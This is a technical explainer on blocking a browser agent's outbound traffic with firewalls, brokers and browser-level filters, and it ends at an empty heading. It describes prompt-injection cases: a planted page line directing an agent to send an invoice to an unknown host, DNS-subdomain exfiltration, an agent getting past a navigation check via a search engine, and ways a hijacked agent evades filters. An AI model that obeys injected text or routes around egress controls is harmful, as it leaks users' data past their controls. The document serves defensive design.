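# Blocking an AI browser agent's outbound traffic with an operating-system firewall or broker

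## What a browser agent sends, and where the trust boundary lies

A browser agent is software in which a language model reads web pages and operates a browser to carry out a task for a user. It has to send traffic to the websites it visits and, usually, to the company that runs the model. Network engineers call this outgoing traffic egress. The machine's owner can filter egress with a firewall, which applies rules, or route it through a broker, a separate program that opens connections on the agent's behalf. Administrators used both methods on servers and office computers long before language models existed. The methods are harder to apply to a browser agent because it chooses its next destination partly from text that strangers have written.

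Suppose a clerk has an agent sign in to a supplier's web portal each month, fetch the invoice and enter it in the company's accounts system. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among its sample tasks. One month, a page on the portal contains an instruction to send the invoice to a host that nobody at the company recognizes. If the model follows it, something outside the model has to stop the transfer.

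### The parts of an agent and where they run

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose agents, but its description also fits browser agents. It adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model chooses the next action. A control program assembles the model's input, parses its output and carries out the action. A browser agent's main tool is the browser, but it may have others that read files, run commands or query a calendar. The control program, the browser and the other tools make up the agent runtime, the processes that run the agent on a machine.

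*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a browser agent alternates between observing a page and acting on it. The observation may be a screenshot, or structured text such as the DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements) or the accessibility tree (the simplified description that browsers prepare for screen readers). The agent may then act by clicking an element or opening a new address.

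The model returns text, the control program finds a request to open an address in that text, and the browser, not the model, connects to the website. An egress filter therefore acts on ordinary processes and works the same way whatever led the model to request that address.

The model usually runs on a vendor's servers, although Pirch and colleagues note that it can also run locally. The browser's location varies more. *GapLeak* (2026) compares three agents that work on the user's side. BrowserUse is a desktop application that launches its own browser instance and controls it through Playwright, an automation library. DoBrowser is a Chrome extension that reads the user's active tab. Agent-E injects a script overlay into the page.

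An administrator can write a firewall rule for a browser that the agent launched for itself, but an extension shares the browser with a person. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an agent that works in the user's own Chrome profile, with the user's signed-in sessions, and groups its tabs together. Chrome opens connections for both the user's tabs and the agent's, so an operating-system rule that names Chrome applies to both. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension the ability to fill in forms and send messages from Chrome, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks for you* (2026). OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a middle option, a browser that runs on the user's machine inside the ChatGPT application and has its own cookies and sign-ins.

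OpenAI's hosted browser runs on a separate computer in the vendor's cloud, so a task can continue after the clerk shuts down their own machine. The clerk's machine exchanges traffic with OpenAI, and OpenAI's machine exchanges traffic with the supplier's portal, the accounts system and, if the attack succeeds, the unknown host. A firewall on the clerk's machine can therefore block OpenAI altogether or let everything through, but it cannot block the unknown host alone.

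The remaining control is the vendor's own. By default, ChatGPT asks the user before the cloud browser opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only when one seems unsafe, or can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. The company could use those signatures to recognise the agent at the accounts system, but not to keep it away from the unknown host.

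Vendors can restrict egress on their side. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, describes an earlier hosted agent that combined a remote browser with a terminal whose network access OpenAI had limited. But customers who want to set and check the rules themselves need the agent runtime on a machine they control, such as the clerk's computer or a company server.

### One web request, step by step

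Suppose the runtime is on the clerk's computer and the agent opens the supplier's portal. The browser goes through four steps before any page appears, and a different part of the exchange is readable at each step.

1. The browser needs a numerical address for the portal's host name, so the computer sends a query to a name server, or resolver, using the Domain Name System (DNS). Classic DNS has no encryption, and anyone on the path can read the full host name. If the computer uses encrypted DNS, an observer on the path learns only which resolver it contacted.

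2. The browser opens a TCP connection, the basic two-way channel of the internet, to the address it received. The two machines' addresses and port numbers are readable. The host name is not part of this step, and one address may serve thousands of unrelated sites. On the clerk's own computer the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, also has a record of which process asked for the connection. The packets carry no such record once they leave.

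3. The browser starts encryption with a TLS greeting. This first message normally states the wanted host name in the clear, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a machine serving many sites can present the right certificate. There are ways to hide or misstate the name.

4. The browser sends the HTTP request inside the encrypted channel. The request holds the path of the page, the cookies that prove the clerk is signed in, and any data the agent submits. An observer outside can still measure the size and timing of the traffic but cannot read its contents, unless a broker decrypts the traffic on the way.

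The invoice would normally leave only at the fourth step, in the body of a request or in a long web address. A filter that works on the earlier steps has to allow or block the connection before the data moves, based only on a domain name or IP address. It does this once per connection, but browsers keep a connection open and send many requests through it. Some sites use a newer protocol, QUIC, which combines the second and third steps and runs over UDP instead of TCP, so a rule written only for TCP misses it.

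A DNS lookup can leak data before any TCP connection opens, so a control that starts at the connection acts too late to stop the leak. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out on several agentic browsers. In one, the testers had an agent look up made-up subdomains of a permitted site. The subdomains contained the stolen data, which was sent out in unencrypted DNS queries.

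A system outside the agent can take over a browser's traffic without changing the address the agent uses. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team does this to test its own browser agent against imitation websites. The agent opens a real address, such as YouTube's, in a sandboxed browser. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches outside DNS or the public internet and routes it to a local proxy, which returns the imitation page. Google built this for testing, not to restrict a working agent, and the proxy did not have to judge which real sites were acceptable.

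### Prompt injection, and why instructions do not enforce anything

The line on the supplier's portal is a prompt injection, which is text in a page or file that the model treats as an instruction even though the user never gave it. In the indirect form, an attacker plants the text for the agent to find. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. The text can appear on a malicious site, in a frame that displays another company's content, or in a user review. The supplier in the example may therefore be honest, since anyone who can add text to the portal could have planted the line.

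The attack works because the model cannot reliably tell material it should read from instructions it should follow. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) points out that the model processes both together as tokens, or units of text. In its simplest test, Trail of Bits planted text that told an agent to write the user's name into a web address and open it. The firm found that the models' safety training was no real obstacle in practice. It did not name the products, so outsiders cannot check how widely the finding applies, but Parker also describes Chrome's planning model as "inherently vulnerable" once it reads untrusted pages.

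Telling the model never to send company data to unfamiliar hosts is worth doing, but the instruction is only more text in the same input. Pirch and colleagues make this point about the security guidance in agents' configuration files, which only the model applies and later text can override. In the position paper *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the restrictions on itself. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from production experience and recommends limiting an agent's domains and actions in code rather than relying on the model's judgement.

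An enforcement point, by contrast, is where a connection is allowed or stopped. Instructions to the model don't stop a connection if the model ignores them, but a kernel rule that forbids the connection blocks it regardless of what a page led the model to do.

Model-level defences are still useful. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and has a second model, isolated from page content, check each proposed action against the user's goal. These measures should make injections succeed less often, and Pirch and colleagues regard such defences as valid and separate from their own proposals. *The Cognitive Firewall* treats the model as semi-trusted, while Pirch and colleagues treat it as completely untrusted. The stricter assumption seems right for an egress filter and has little downside, because a rule designed for a model that obeys the attacker also holds when the model resists.

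### Writing down the boundary

The trust boundary is the line between the destinations an agent may contact and all others, as the user or operator has set it. For the invoice task the company can write it as a short allowlist:

- the supplier's portal
- the company's accounts system
- the model's endpoint, which is the address where the vendor's servers receive the agent's input
- the company's own resolver, which answers only for the names above

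Everything else, including any unknown host, is outside the trust boundary. This is default deny, which blocks whatever the operator has not expressly allowed. Tran and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 networking proposal called "Off by Default". Their version for agents is stricter than the list above, because each task would receive a revocable permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. An ordinary firewall rule covers only the destination.

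The agent needs to reach the model's endpoint or it stops at its first turn, and much of the data goes there. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Codex Chrome extension, text from pages and screenshots can become part of the model's context, so the invoice's contents will probably reach the vendor on every successful run. Trail of Bits treats the model's servers as a trust zone separate from the agent's software on the user's machine, the websites and the wider internet, and warns that data sent there leaves the user's control entirely. The boundary can therefore limit who else receives the invoice, but it cannot keep the invoice inside the company unless the company runs the model itself.

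A firewall here means a filter, mainly one in the operating system, that allows or blocks traffic by rule. With a firewall, the agent's browser connects directly to the portal, and its attempt to reach the unknown host fails. A broker is a separate process, usually a proxy, that checks each connection request and opens the permitted connections for the agent. The browser then connects only to the broker, which connects to the portal but refuses to connect to the unknown host.

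The firewall or broker has to cover the whole agent runtime. Pirch and colleagues observe that if a filter covers only some channels, an attacker can use another, such as a shell command when the browser is restricted. The operator must also decide what happens when the control fails. A broker that fails closed leaves the agent with no network until someone repairs it. If it fails open, the agent keeps running unfiltered, and an attacker who can crash the broker can bypass the filter.

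With these pieces in place, the attack in the example fails. The model follows the planted line and the browser tries to look up the unknown host, but the resolver refuses. If the line gives a numerical address instead of a name, the firewall or broker refuses the connection. Destination rules would not stop the agent if the line told it to paste the invoice into a message form on the portal, addressed to the attacker's account there, because that request goes to a permitted destination. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed connection rules can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved endpoint but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one.

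Engineers disagree about where to block traffic. Some would do it in the browser, which has access to the page, the tab and the full address of each request before encryption. Others prefer operating-system firewall rules, which apply to every program in the agent runtime. A third group would give the agent no network access except through a broker outside its sandbox, and a fourth would hold each connection until a separate verifier allows or rejects it. The choice depends largely on three disputed questions: how much a filter can learn from encrypted traffic, whether the agent's software can change or disable the control, and how tightly traffic can be restricted before the agent can no longer browse, given that a typical web page loads material from hosts the user never chose.

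## The view that the browser should filter its own requests

Destination rules cannot stop the agent from pasting the invoice into a message form on the supplier's portal, or from paying an invoice there that it was only meant to read. The case for filtering in the browser is that the same host can receive both harmless and harmful requests, and the browser has the information to tell them apart.

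Besides the address and the tab, the browser has each request's method (GET to fetch a page, POST to submit data), its unencrypted contents and the signed-in session it belongs to. A rule in the browser can therefore allow the request that fetches an invoice and refuse the one that pays it. A broker that decrypts traffic could also read the address and contents and apply the same rule, but what the page showed when the agent clicked is much harder to learn from outside the browser.

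### Why clicks make poor rules

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains why restricting a browser agent's clicks, typing and scrolling doesn't work. A rule that forbids clicks at a certain point on the screen doesn't reliably block any particular action, because that point may hold a different button on another site or at another screen size. The same click command can open an email or delete it.

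Rules on navigation have a similar weakness. When the researchers added a check to BrowserUse's navigation tool, the agent got around it by searching on DuckDuckGo. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that leads to a given page, especially when an attacker has written part of the content.

An action that changes something on a website usually reaches the site's server as an HTTP request, however the agent performs it. An order on Amazon, for example, produces a POST request to a particular checkout address. CELLMATE, built as a Chrome extension, therefore checks requests. To interpret them, it needs an "agent sitemap", a table that matches each security-relevant request on a site to a named action. In the partial sitemap for Amazon, a GET request for the cart page is ViewCart, and the POST request that completes a purchase is PlaceOrder.

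### From a task to an enforced rule

CELLMATE works in three phases, which the researchers call registration, policy selection and policy enforcement.

Registration happens before any agent runs. The site's developers publish the agent sitemap at a known address, much as many sites already publish a list of pages for search engines. The developers or a trusted third party, such as a company administrator, also write a library of policies. Each policy allows, denies or conditionally allows one or more named actions.

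When the user states a task, a language model identifies the sites the task names and picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish. It also fills in any limits, such as a maximum price. The model receives only the user's prompt and the policy library, so text planted on a web page cannot influence the permissions it selects. The user reviews the selection in a dialog and can change it. If the task doesn't name a site, CELLMATE grants no access.

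CELLMATE binds the confirmed policies to the browser session the agent uses. The extension intercepts every HTTP request from that session and looks it up in a table compiled from the policies. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. The same rules would presumably apply to a person browsing in that session, which is a reason to give the agent its own session.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check out an Amazon cart if the total is $50 or less. The model selects the `purchase_amount_leq` policy and sets its `maxAmount` to 50. When the agent presses the order button, the extension classifies the POST request as PlaceOrder and compares the cart total with the limit. If the total is $62, the extension blocks the request before it reaches Amazon.

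The cart total appears only on the checkout page, not in the order request. The browser discards that page before it sends the order, so CELLMATE has to read the total beforehand and store it. A filter outside the browser would struggle to do this even with decrypted traffic.

Rules that depend on the page have their own problems. The stored total may be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and immediately places the order, so the researchers added a small proxy between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes. Two carts of $49 would each pass the test, so a policy can also count orders and allow only one.

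The company's administrator could define three actions for the supplier's portal (read an invoice, pay an invoice, send a message) and allow only the first. The message that carries the invoice to the attacker would then fail, even though it goes to a permitted host.

### What the tests covered

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks from retail sites, travel sites and version-control sites, where programmers store and review code. They used three models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in the limits was harder, and on the 32 retail tasks that needed a figure or another argument, the models got both the policies and the arguments right in 26 to 31.

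Some of the errors left the agent without a permission it needed, which is inconvenient but safe. Others gave it a permission it didn't need, leaving the user's review as the only safeguard. The protection therefore depends partly on how carefully users read the dialog box.

The researchers tested blocking on GitLab, a version-control site. Recent models resist many standard prompt injections, so a test using those would have been too easy. Instead, they wrote 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's actions directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. These actions included trying to delete projects, steal access tokens and add the attacker as a collaborator. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, GitLab's term for reports of bugs and tasks. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

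This is good evidence that the enforcement works whatever the model does. But every attack in the test needed an action that the policy forbade. The researchers acknowledge that CELLMATE cannot stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent that is allowed to comment on an issue can post any comment, including one that contains company data.

CELLMATE slowed page navigation on GitLab by about 7% to 15%. A series of 11 page navigations took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. A user would hardly notice the delay next to the time a model takes to choose each action.

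The larger burden is writing the sitemaps. The researchers wrote the GitLab one by hand, covering 51 project functions, and someone has to update a sitemap when the site changes. Where a sitemap is incomplete, CELLMATE falls back to whatever protection existed before. CELLMATE also doesn't interpret WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates.

A company could probably do this work for the two sites in the invoice task, but an agent that browses widely would need many websites to publish sitemaps. The researchers had not yet taken the proposal to a standards body.

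### Allowlists in Chrome's management policy

Administrators can already apply a simpler filter through Chrome's enterprise policies, the settings organizations use to manage the browser on staff computers. *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) shows how to use them with AgentCore Browser, a hosted browser for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). To make the browser deny requests by default, the administrator sets `URLBlocklist` to an asterisk, which blocks every address, and lists the exceptions in `URLAllowlist`. AWS gives the example of an agent that processes invoices on one portal and doesn't need search engines or social media.

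In AWS's demonstration, the list allowed the AWS documentation site and some related domains. A script loaded a documentation page and then tried to open Wikipedia, which Chrome blocked. The agent's prompt and reasoning played no part in the outcome. But the demonstration tested only two addresses, both through page navigation, so it doesn't show whether the policy would stop a script on an allowed page from sending data to another host in the background.

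AWS separates managed policies, which apply to every session of a browser, from recommended ones, which a developer can set for a single session. Recommended policies cannot override managed ones, so a security team can set the limits while developers work on the agent. However, according to AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies*, the service reads the policy files when someone creates the browser or starts the session, and ignores later edits. To remove a site from a managed list, a company would have to create another browser with the new list.

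As with OpenAI's cloud browser, a firewall on the clerk's machine can't filter the individual sites that AgentCore Browser visits. Unlike OpenAI, AWS lets the customer write the list of domains. The same policy file can also block downloads and turn off autofill and the password manager, which leaves a hijacked agent fewer ways to do harm. This method is easier to deploy than CELLMATE, but a list of domains can't distinguish reading an invoice from paying it, so it loses most of the advantage of filtering in the browser.

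### Keeping track of where data came from

CELLMATE and Chrome's URL lists decide whether the agent may perform an action or visit an address, but neither tracks whether the text in a request came from another site. Browsers have long handled a version of this problem with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as https), a host name and a port number. The policy doesn't stop an agent from carrying text from one site to another, because the agent reads both sites itself.

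Trail of Bits divides the unwanted data flows in agentic browsers into four classes:

- Injection adds untrusted material to the agent's conversation.
- "Context in" brings sensitive data from the user's websites into the conversation.
- "Reverse context in" uses data from the conversation to change something on a website or in the browser, such as a login or the browsing history.
- "Context out" puts data from the conversation into a request to the outside.

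An attacker can do more harm by combining injection with "context in" and "context out". Injection and "context out" together can leak the conversation, and "context in" adds the user's private data to what can leak. An egress filter acts on "context out", so it can stop the leak even after the other steps have succeeded.

For the short term, the firm recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies or history. It also recommends splitting broad tools into narrow ones, each for a single service. It suggests showing the user the exact text that goes to the model, but expects people to approve long documents without reading them.

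Its main long-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely, and if it held one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. If it held two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

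The rule is clear but very strict. In the invoice task, the agent starts on the supplier's portal, so the rule would stop it from opening the accounts system afterwards. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the idea needs more research and careful design. Chrome's Origin Sets are looser because, as Google points out, an agent may have to collect ingredients on one site and fill a shopping cart on another. According to Meng and colleagues, Origin Sets distinguish only read-only from read-write access, which is coarser than CELLMATE's named actions.

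*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry private data across origins. Each agent handled private information on one page and then visited a second page containing planted instructions. All five agentic browsers leaked data in some runs, although the ordinary same-origin policy was in force. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written injections, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data in as few as 3% of runs for one pair of page types and in every run for others. The researchers ran ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet only three times per pair for each model, so those rates are rough.

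The researchers then added a filter called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels data by origin and applies the same label to anything the agent writes using that data. If the label doesn't match the page about to receive the text, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user. The leak rate in the benchmark fell to zero, and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer.

In the invoice task, copying the amount from the portal into the accounts system crosses origins, so the clerk would get a warning every month and might learn to approve it without looking. SOPGuard would allow a leak through the portal's message form, because the form has the same origin as the invoice. CELLMATE's rules on actions could stop that leak, which suggests that a browser filter needs rules on both origins and actions.

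### A filter inside the program it restrains

The main objection to this view is that the filter is part of the program it is supposed to restrain, so an attacker who takes over the browser may be able to switch the filter off. Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers use builds of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. A prompt injection could then lead to control of the whole browser.

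CELLMATE, by Meng and colleagues, depends on a trusted browser with no malicious extensions, and on an agent that cannot change browser settings or use developer tools. The last condition is awkward because many agents control the browser through Chrome's developer-tools interface, and AWS warns that disabling that interface by policy will break the automation. The agent's control program therefore keeps powerful access to the browser, which contains the filter.

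The filter also covers only the browser, so a command in a terminal can bypass it. CELLMATE avoids the problem by assuming that the agent acts only within web pages. The Chrome policies don't apply to AgentCore Code Interpreter, a companion AWS service in which agents run code.

Supporters can reply that the browser filter can be combined with other controls. Meng and colleagues describe firewalls and proxies outside the browser as authoritative but coarse. They chose an extension because it is easy to install, and say an operator could enforce the same design with a stronger mechanism, such as a change to the browser's own code. Changing the code would give the tightest control over requests, but someone would have to maintain the modified browser.

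One AWS example combines a Chrome policy with a private network whose connections the customer can restrict separately. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes a network firewall with a domain allowlist as the first of several layers of defense. With both browser and network controls in place, an intact browser can refuse to pay an invoice on a permitted site, and a compromised browser still cannot connect directly to the unknown host.

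The reply is convincing, but it changes the claim. Once an attacker controls the browser, the firewall still limits which destinations it can reach, but reading a page can no longer be distinguished from making a payment. A company that wants its trust boundary to hold when the browser is compromised must also enforce it outside the browser.

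## The view that the operating system's firewall should block by rule

A browser must request a network connection from the kernel, which either sets it up or returns an error. The same is true of a script the agent writes, a command-line tool it starts, or malicious code that has taken over the browser. Supporters of operating-system rules want the block in the kernel because all these programs depend on it for network access.

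NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes this case for coding agents. An agent's application can inspect a command before it starts, but can't control the command once it runs as a separate process. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, reports that attackers often exploit this by calling a restricted tool through a permitted one. Operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. The argument applies to browser agents with little change, since their terminal commands bypass a filter in the browser.

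The kernel has less information than the browser, though, so a firewall rule has to rely on addresses, ports and the identity of the process. The administrator has to separate the agent's traffic from everything else on the machine and then describe the permitted destinations in terms the kernel can check, and both steps are difficult with a browser.

### How a rule selects the agent's traffic

On Linux, the simplest way to block the agent's traffic is by user account. Every process runs under a numeric user ID, and every socket (the kernel's record of one end of a connection) carries the ID of the user whose process opened it. The packet filter's "owner match" compares this ID with the one in a rule. Child processes inherit the ID, so if the agent has its own account, a single rule can cover the control program, the browser and anything they start.

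An administrator can separate two programs that share an account by putting them in different cgroups, which are groups of processes. A new process automatically joins its parent's group. The administrator can name the group in a packet-filter rule or attach a small eBPF program that the kernel runs whenever a member of the group opens a connection. In systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, a service with `IPAddressDeny=any` and `IPAddressAllow=localhost` can exchange traffic only with its own machine. Cgroups are weaker than a separate account because an agent that runs as the user may be able to have the user's service manager start a process outside the group.

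A network namespace removes a process's network access instead of filtering its traffic. A new namespace has its own interfaces and routes, and it starts with only a loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. Processes inside it have no route out, so there is no outbound traffic to block. The administrator can then add a single link, for example to a broker. The namespace's loopback is separate from the host's, so the agent can't use it to reach other services on the machine. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, bases its Linux sandbox on Bubblewrap, a tool that can create such namespaces, according to the *Windows* page of the Codex documentation.

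Windows filters traffic through the Windows Filtering Platform. Forshaw (2021), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, explains that the Windows Firewall service converts an administrator's rules into the platform's lower-level filters. Third-party firewalls replace Microsoft's firewall but configure the same platform. A rule can select traffic by user account, by the program's file path or by the identity of an installed app package. But a block rule in Windows Firewall normally overrides an allow rule, so the administrator has to leave permitted addresses out of the block rule for the agent's account, rather than block everything and then add an exception for the supplier's portal.

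macOS has a packet filter, pf, that can match TCP and UDP traffic by user. Apple also provides a framework called Network Extension, which lets a developer build a content filter. macOS passes each new connection to the filter, along with the identity of the app that opened it and, in many cases, the host name, and the filter allows or drops it. This gives finer control than pf, but someone has to write and sign the filter, and the user or the company's device management has to approve it.

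### How Codex uses separate accounts on Windows

OpenAI's work on Codex shows how hard it can be to select one program's traffic. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes the company's first attempt, which avoided asking for administrator rights and so generally couldn't install firewall rules. Instead, it set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead local address, and placed fake copies of SSH, a remote-login tool, ahead of the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" because any program could ignore the variables and open a socket directly.

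OpenAI then turned to Windows Firewall and found that none of the available selectors fitted:

- A rule for `codex.exe` didn't cover the Git and Python processes that Codex started.
- A rule for `python.exe` would block every Python program on the machine.
- A rule for the user account would block the developer as well.
- Windows couldn't match a rule to the extra security identity that OpenAI had attached to sandboxed processes.

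The solution was to run the agent's commands under separate accounts. Codex now creates two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic only from the first. According to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex uses the second when the user's permission settings grant network access. An administrator must approve the setup, but Codex itself can then run without elevated rights.

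OpenAI confirmed this design in its documentation in May 2026. It calls the version with separate users and firewall rules "elevated" and recommends it. If setup fails, Codex can fall back to an "unelevated" mode, which relies on environment settings again and which OpenAI says has weaker network isolation. Some companies forbid new local accounts or firewall changes on their laptops, which can trigger the fallback. An administrator should therefore check which mode is running before relying on the firewall.

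A browser agent could also run under a separate account, but the all-or-nothing rule wouldn't work for it. Many coding commands can run offline, and Codex's main program connects to the model from outside the sandbox. A browser, however, would load no websites under the offline account and could load any website under the online one. For commands, Codex also has an intermediate option, a proxy that applies OpenAI's list of allowed and denied domains.

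Microsoft is building more selective controls into Windows. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that runs agents' programs in sandboxes. In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) read the source code and found that MXC ties each firewall rule to the identity of one sandboxed package. The rule then applies only to that sandbox, which OpenAI couldn't achieve with its own sandboxed processes.

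MXC was still immature when Holmwood examined it. In the project's June 2026 README, Microsoft listed host filtering as not yet supported on Windows and warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary. In the personal notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, dsebastien reports that the team removed the warning on 6 October, a day before the first stable release, without changing the underlying sandboxes, and still recommends treating MXC as a guard against accidents. Commit messages copied in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026) indicate that OpenAI added MXC to Codex as an optional Windows sandbox in September.

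### A rule that allows only loopback

Suppose the company creates an account called `agent_runner` on the clerk's Linux computer and runs the whole agent runtime under it. The documentation for Fishnet, a security proxy for agents, gives a rule for this case:

```
iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent_runner ! -o lo -j REJECT
```

`-A OUTPUT` adds the rule to the list for traffic that the machine itself sends. The owner match selects packets from `agent_runner`, and `! -o lo` exempts those sent over the loopback interface. `REJECT` blocks the remaining packets and returns an error, so the browser's request fails immediately instead of waiting for a reply.

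For the invoice task, the company also runs a broker on the same computer under a different account. The rule has these effects:

| Attempted connection | Result |
|---|---|
| The control program contacts the model's endpoint directly | Refused |
| The browser contacts the supplier's portal or the accounts system directly | Refused, although both are inside the trust boundary |
| The browser contacts the broker over loopback and requests the portal | Allowed; the broker then opens the outside connection |
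| The browser contacts the unknown host by its numerical address | Refused |
| A script written by the agent contacts the unknown host over UDP | Refused, because the rule covers every protocol |
| The browser looks up a name through a resolver service on the same computer | Allowed; the service forwards the query under its own account |
| The clerk's own browser opens any website | Unaffected, because it runs under the clerk's account |

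The firewall rule makes the broker the only way to the web, and the broker, rather than the rule, applies the company's allowlist. If the agent ignores its proxy settings, as some programs did in OpenAI's first Codex sandbox, it gets an error instead of a connection.

DNS lookups can bypass this rule. The rule checks which account sends each packet, but on many Linux desktops a local resolver service sends the agent's DNS queries out of the computer. An attacker could then leak the invoice through DNS lookups, as in the Trail of Bits attack. Windows and macOS normally use system services for lookups too, so a rule tied to the agent's account can miss them. The company can prevent this by pointing the local service at a company resolver, if that resolver refuses names that aren't allowed instead of forwarding them.

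The agent can also use loopback to reach services on the local machine other than the broker, according to Fishnet's documentation. These might include an SSH tunnel to another network, or the remote-control port of the clerk's own Chrome if someone has turned it on. A network namespace avoids the problem because its loopback is separate from the host's. MXC has a similar limitation, according to the Codex messages copied by Navigara. When Codex manages the sandbox's network through a proxy, it can't also forbid direct connections to the host's loopback.

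The command has further limits. `iptables` handles only IPv4, the older version of the internet's address system. If the clerk's network also supports IPv6, the browser can use it to reach the unknown host, and the rule won't apply. The administrator needs a matching `ip6tables` rule, or one rule for both versions in the newer nftables system. The rule also has no effect on traffic that an earlier rule accepts. Unless the administrator saves the rule, it disappears when the computer restarts, and the agent's access is unrestricted again.

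Fishnet's macOS rules look faulty as printed. The first line blocks the agent's outgoing traffic with the keyword `quick`, which makes pf stop at the first match. The line that permits loopback comes second, so pf should never reach it, and the agent would lose contact with the broker. The printed commands also create a named slot for these rules in pf's configuration but include no line that loads the rules into it. Without that line, neither rule would take effect, and the agent could send traffic anywhere.

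Such mistakes show up quickly in a test. Fishnet suggests making two requests from the agent's account, one to an outside service, which should fail, and one to the local proxy, which should succeed. An administrator should repeat the outside request over IPv6 and try looking up a name that isn't on the allowlist.

### Why addresses are a poor substitute for names

The company could try to replace the broker with firewall exceptions for the portal, the accounts system, the model's endpoint and the resolver. People write such a list with host names, but ordinary kernel rules match IP addresses.

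The portal's address may change. Large sites often use a load balancer, which spreads visitors over several servers, or a content delivery network (CDN), which serves many companies' sites from shared machines. If the supplier's CDN moves the portal to a new address, the old rule blocks the clerk's task. If the CDN later gives the old address to another customer, the rule lets the agent reach that customer's site.

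Shared addresses create a security problem even when the addresses stay the same. Suppose the attacker rents space on the CDN that serves the portal, and both sites share an address. A script run by the agent can connect to that address and then request the attacker's site. The firewall allows the connection because the address is on its list, and the script sends the invoice through the encrypted channel.

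In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) restricted the traffic of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Maiti, who also runs a security firm, gave each type of agent its own list of allowed destinations. Research and development agents, for example, could reach only Anthropic's model service, the code-hosting site GitHub and the project-management service Linear. The lists ran on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs in containers across many servers. Because CDNs and load balancers changed their addresses, Maiti concluded that someone must update the lists regularly or use a controller that follows DNS.

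In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) says that address-based rules are insufficient for this purpose and recommends name-aware rules. His example is a policy for Cilium, eBPF-based networking software for Kubernetes. The policy applies to every pod (a container or small group of containers that shares a network namespace) labeled "agent". Cilium lets these pods contact only the cluster's DNS service, a gateway for the agent's tools, and a single named model endpoint on port 443.

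Cilium makes this work by passing the pod's DNS queries through its own proxy. When the pod looks up the permitted name, Cilium records the addresses in the reply and allows connections to them. If the addresses change, the next lookup updates the rule. A Linux laptop can do much the same without Kubernetes by using dnsmasq, a small resolver that can add the addresses it finds for chosen names to a set that the packet filter checks. But the browser has to use that resolver. If it sends encrypted queries to a different one, dnsmasq can't add the addresses to the set, and the filter blocks the portal.

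Name-aware rules handle changing addresses better than they handle shared ones. The name determines which addresses go on the list, but the kernel still compares addresses when the browser connects. If the attacker's site shares an address with the portal, the rule allows the connection unless something also checks the name the client requests.

Narasimha's DNS rule also contains a wildcard that lets the agent look up any name, so it doesn't prevent the DNS leak. Limiting the pattern to the permitted names would prevent it, and the list would be short for the invoice task.

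The large cloud providers differ in their support for name-aware rules. According to Narasimha, Microsoft's Kubernetes service offers them as a paid add-on, and Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod. Google's service includes them but records at most 50 addresses per name. Amazon's built-in network policies don't support host names, so customers must install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. These limits probably matter less for a single browser than for a busy server, but Narasimha's design is meant for agents that manage servers, and he reports no measurements of it. When an agent's code sandbox needs the wider internet, he recommends a proxy that inspects traffic and human approval rather than a longer list of names.

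### Separating the agent's browser from the user's

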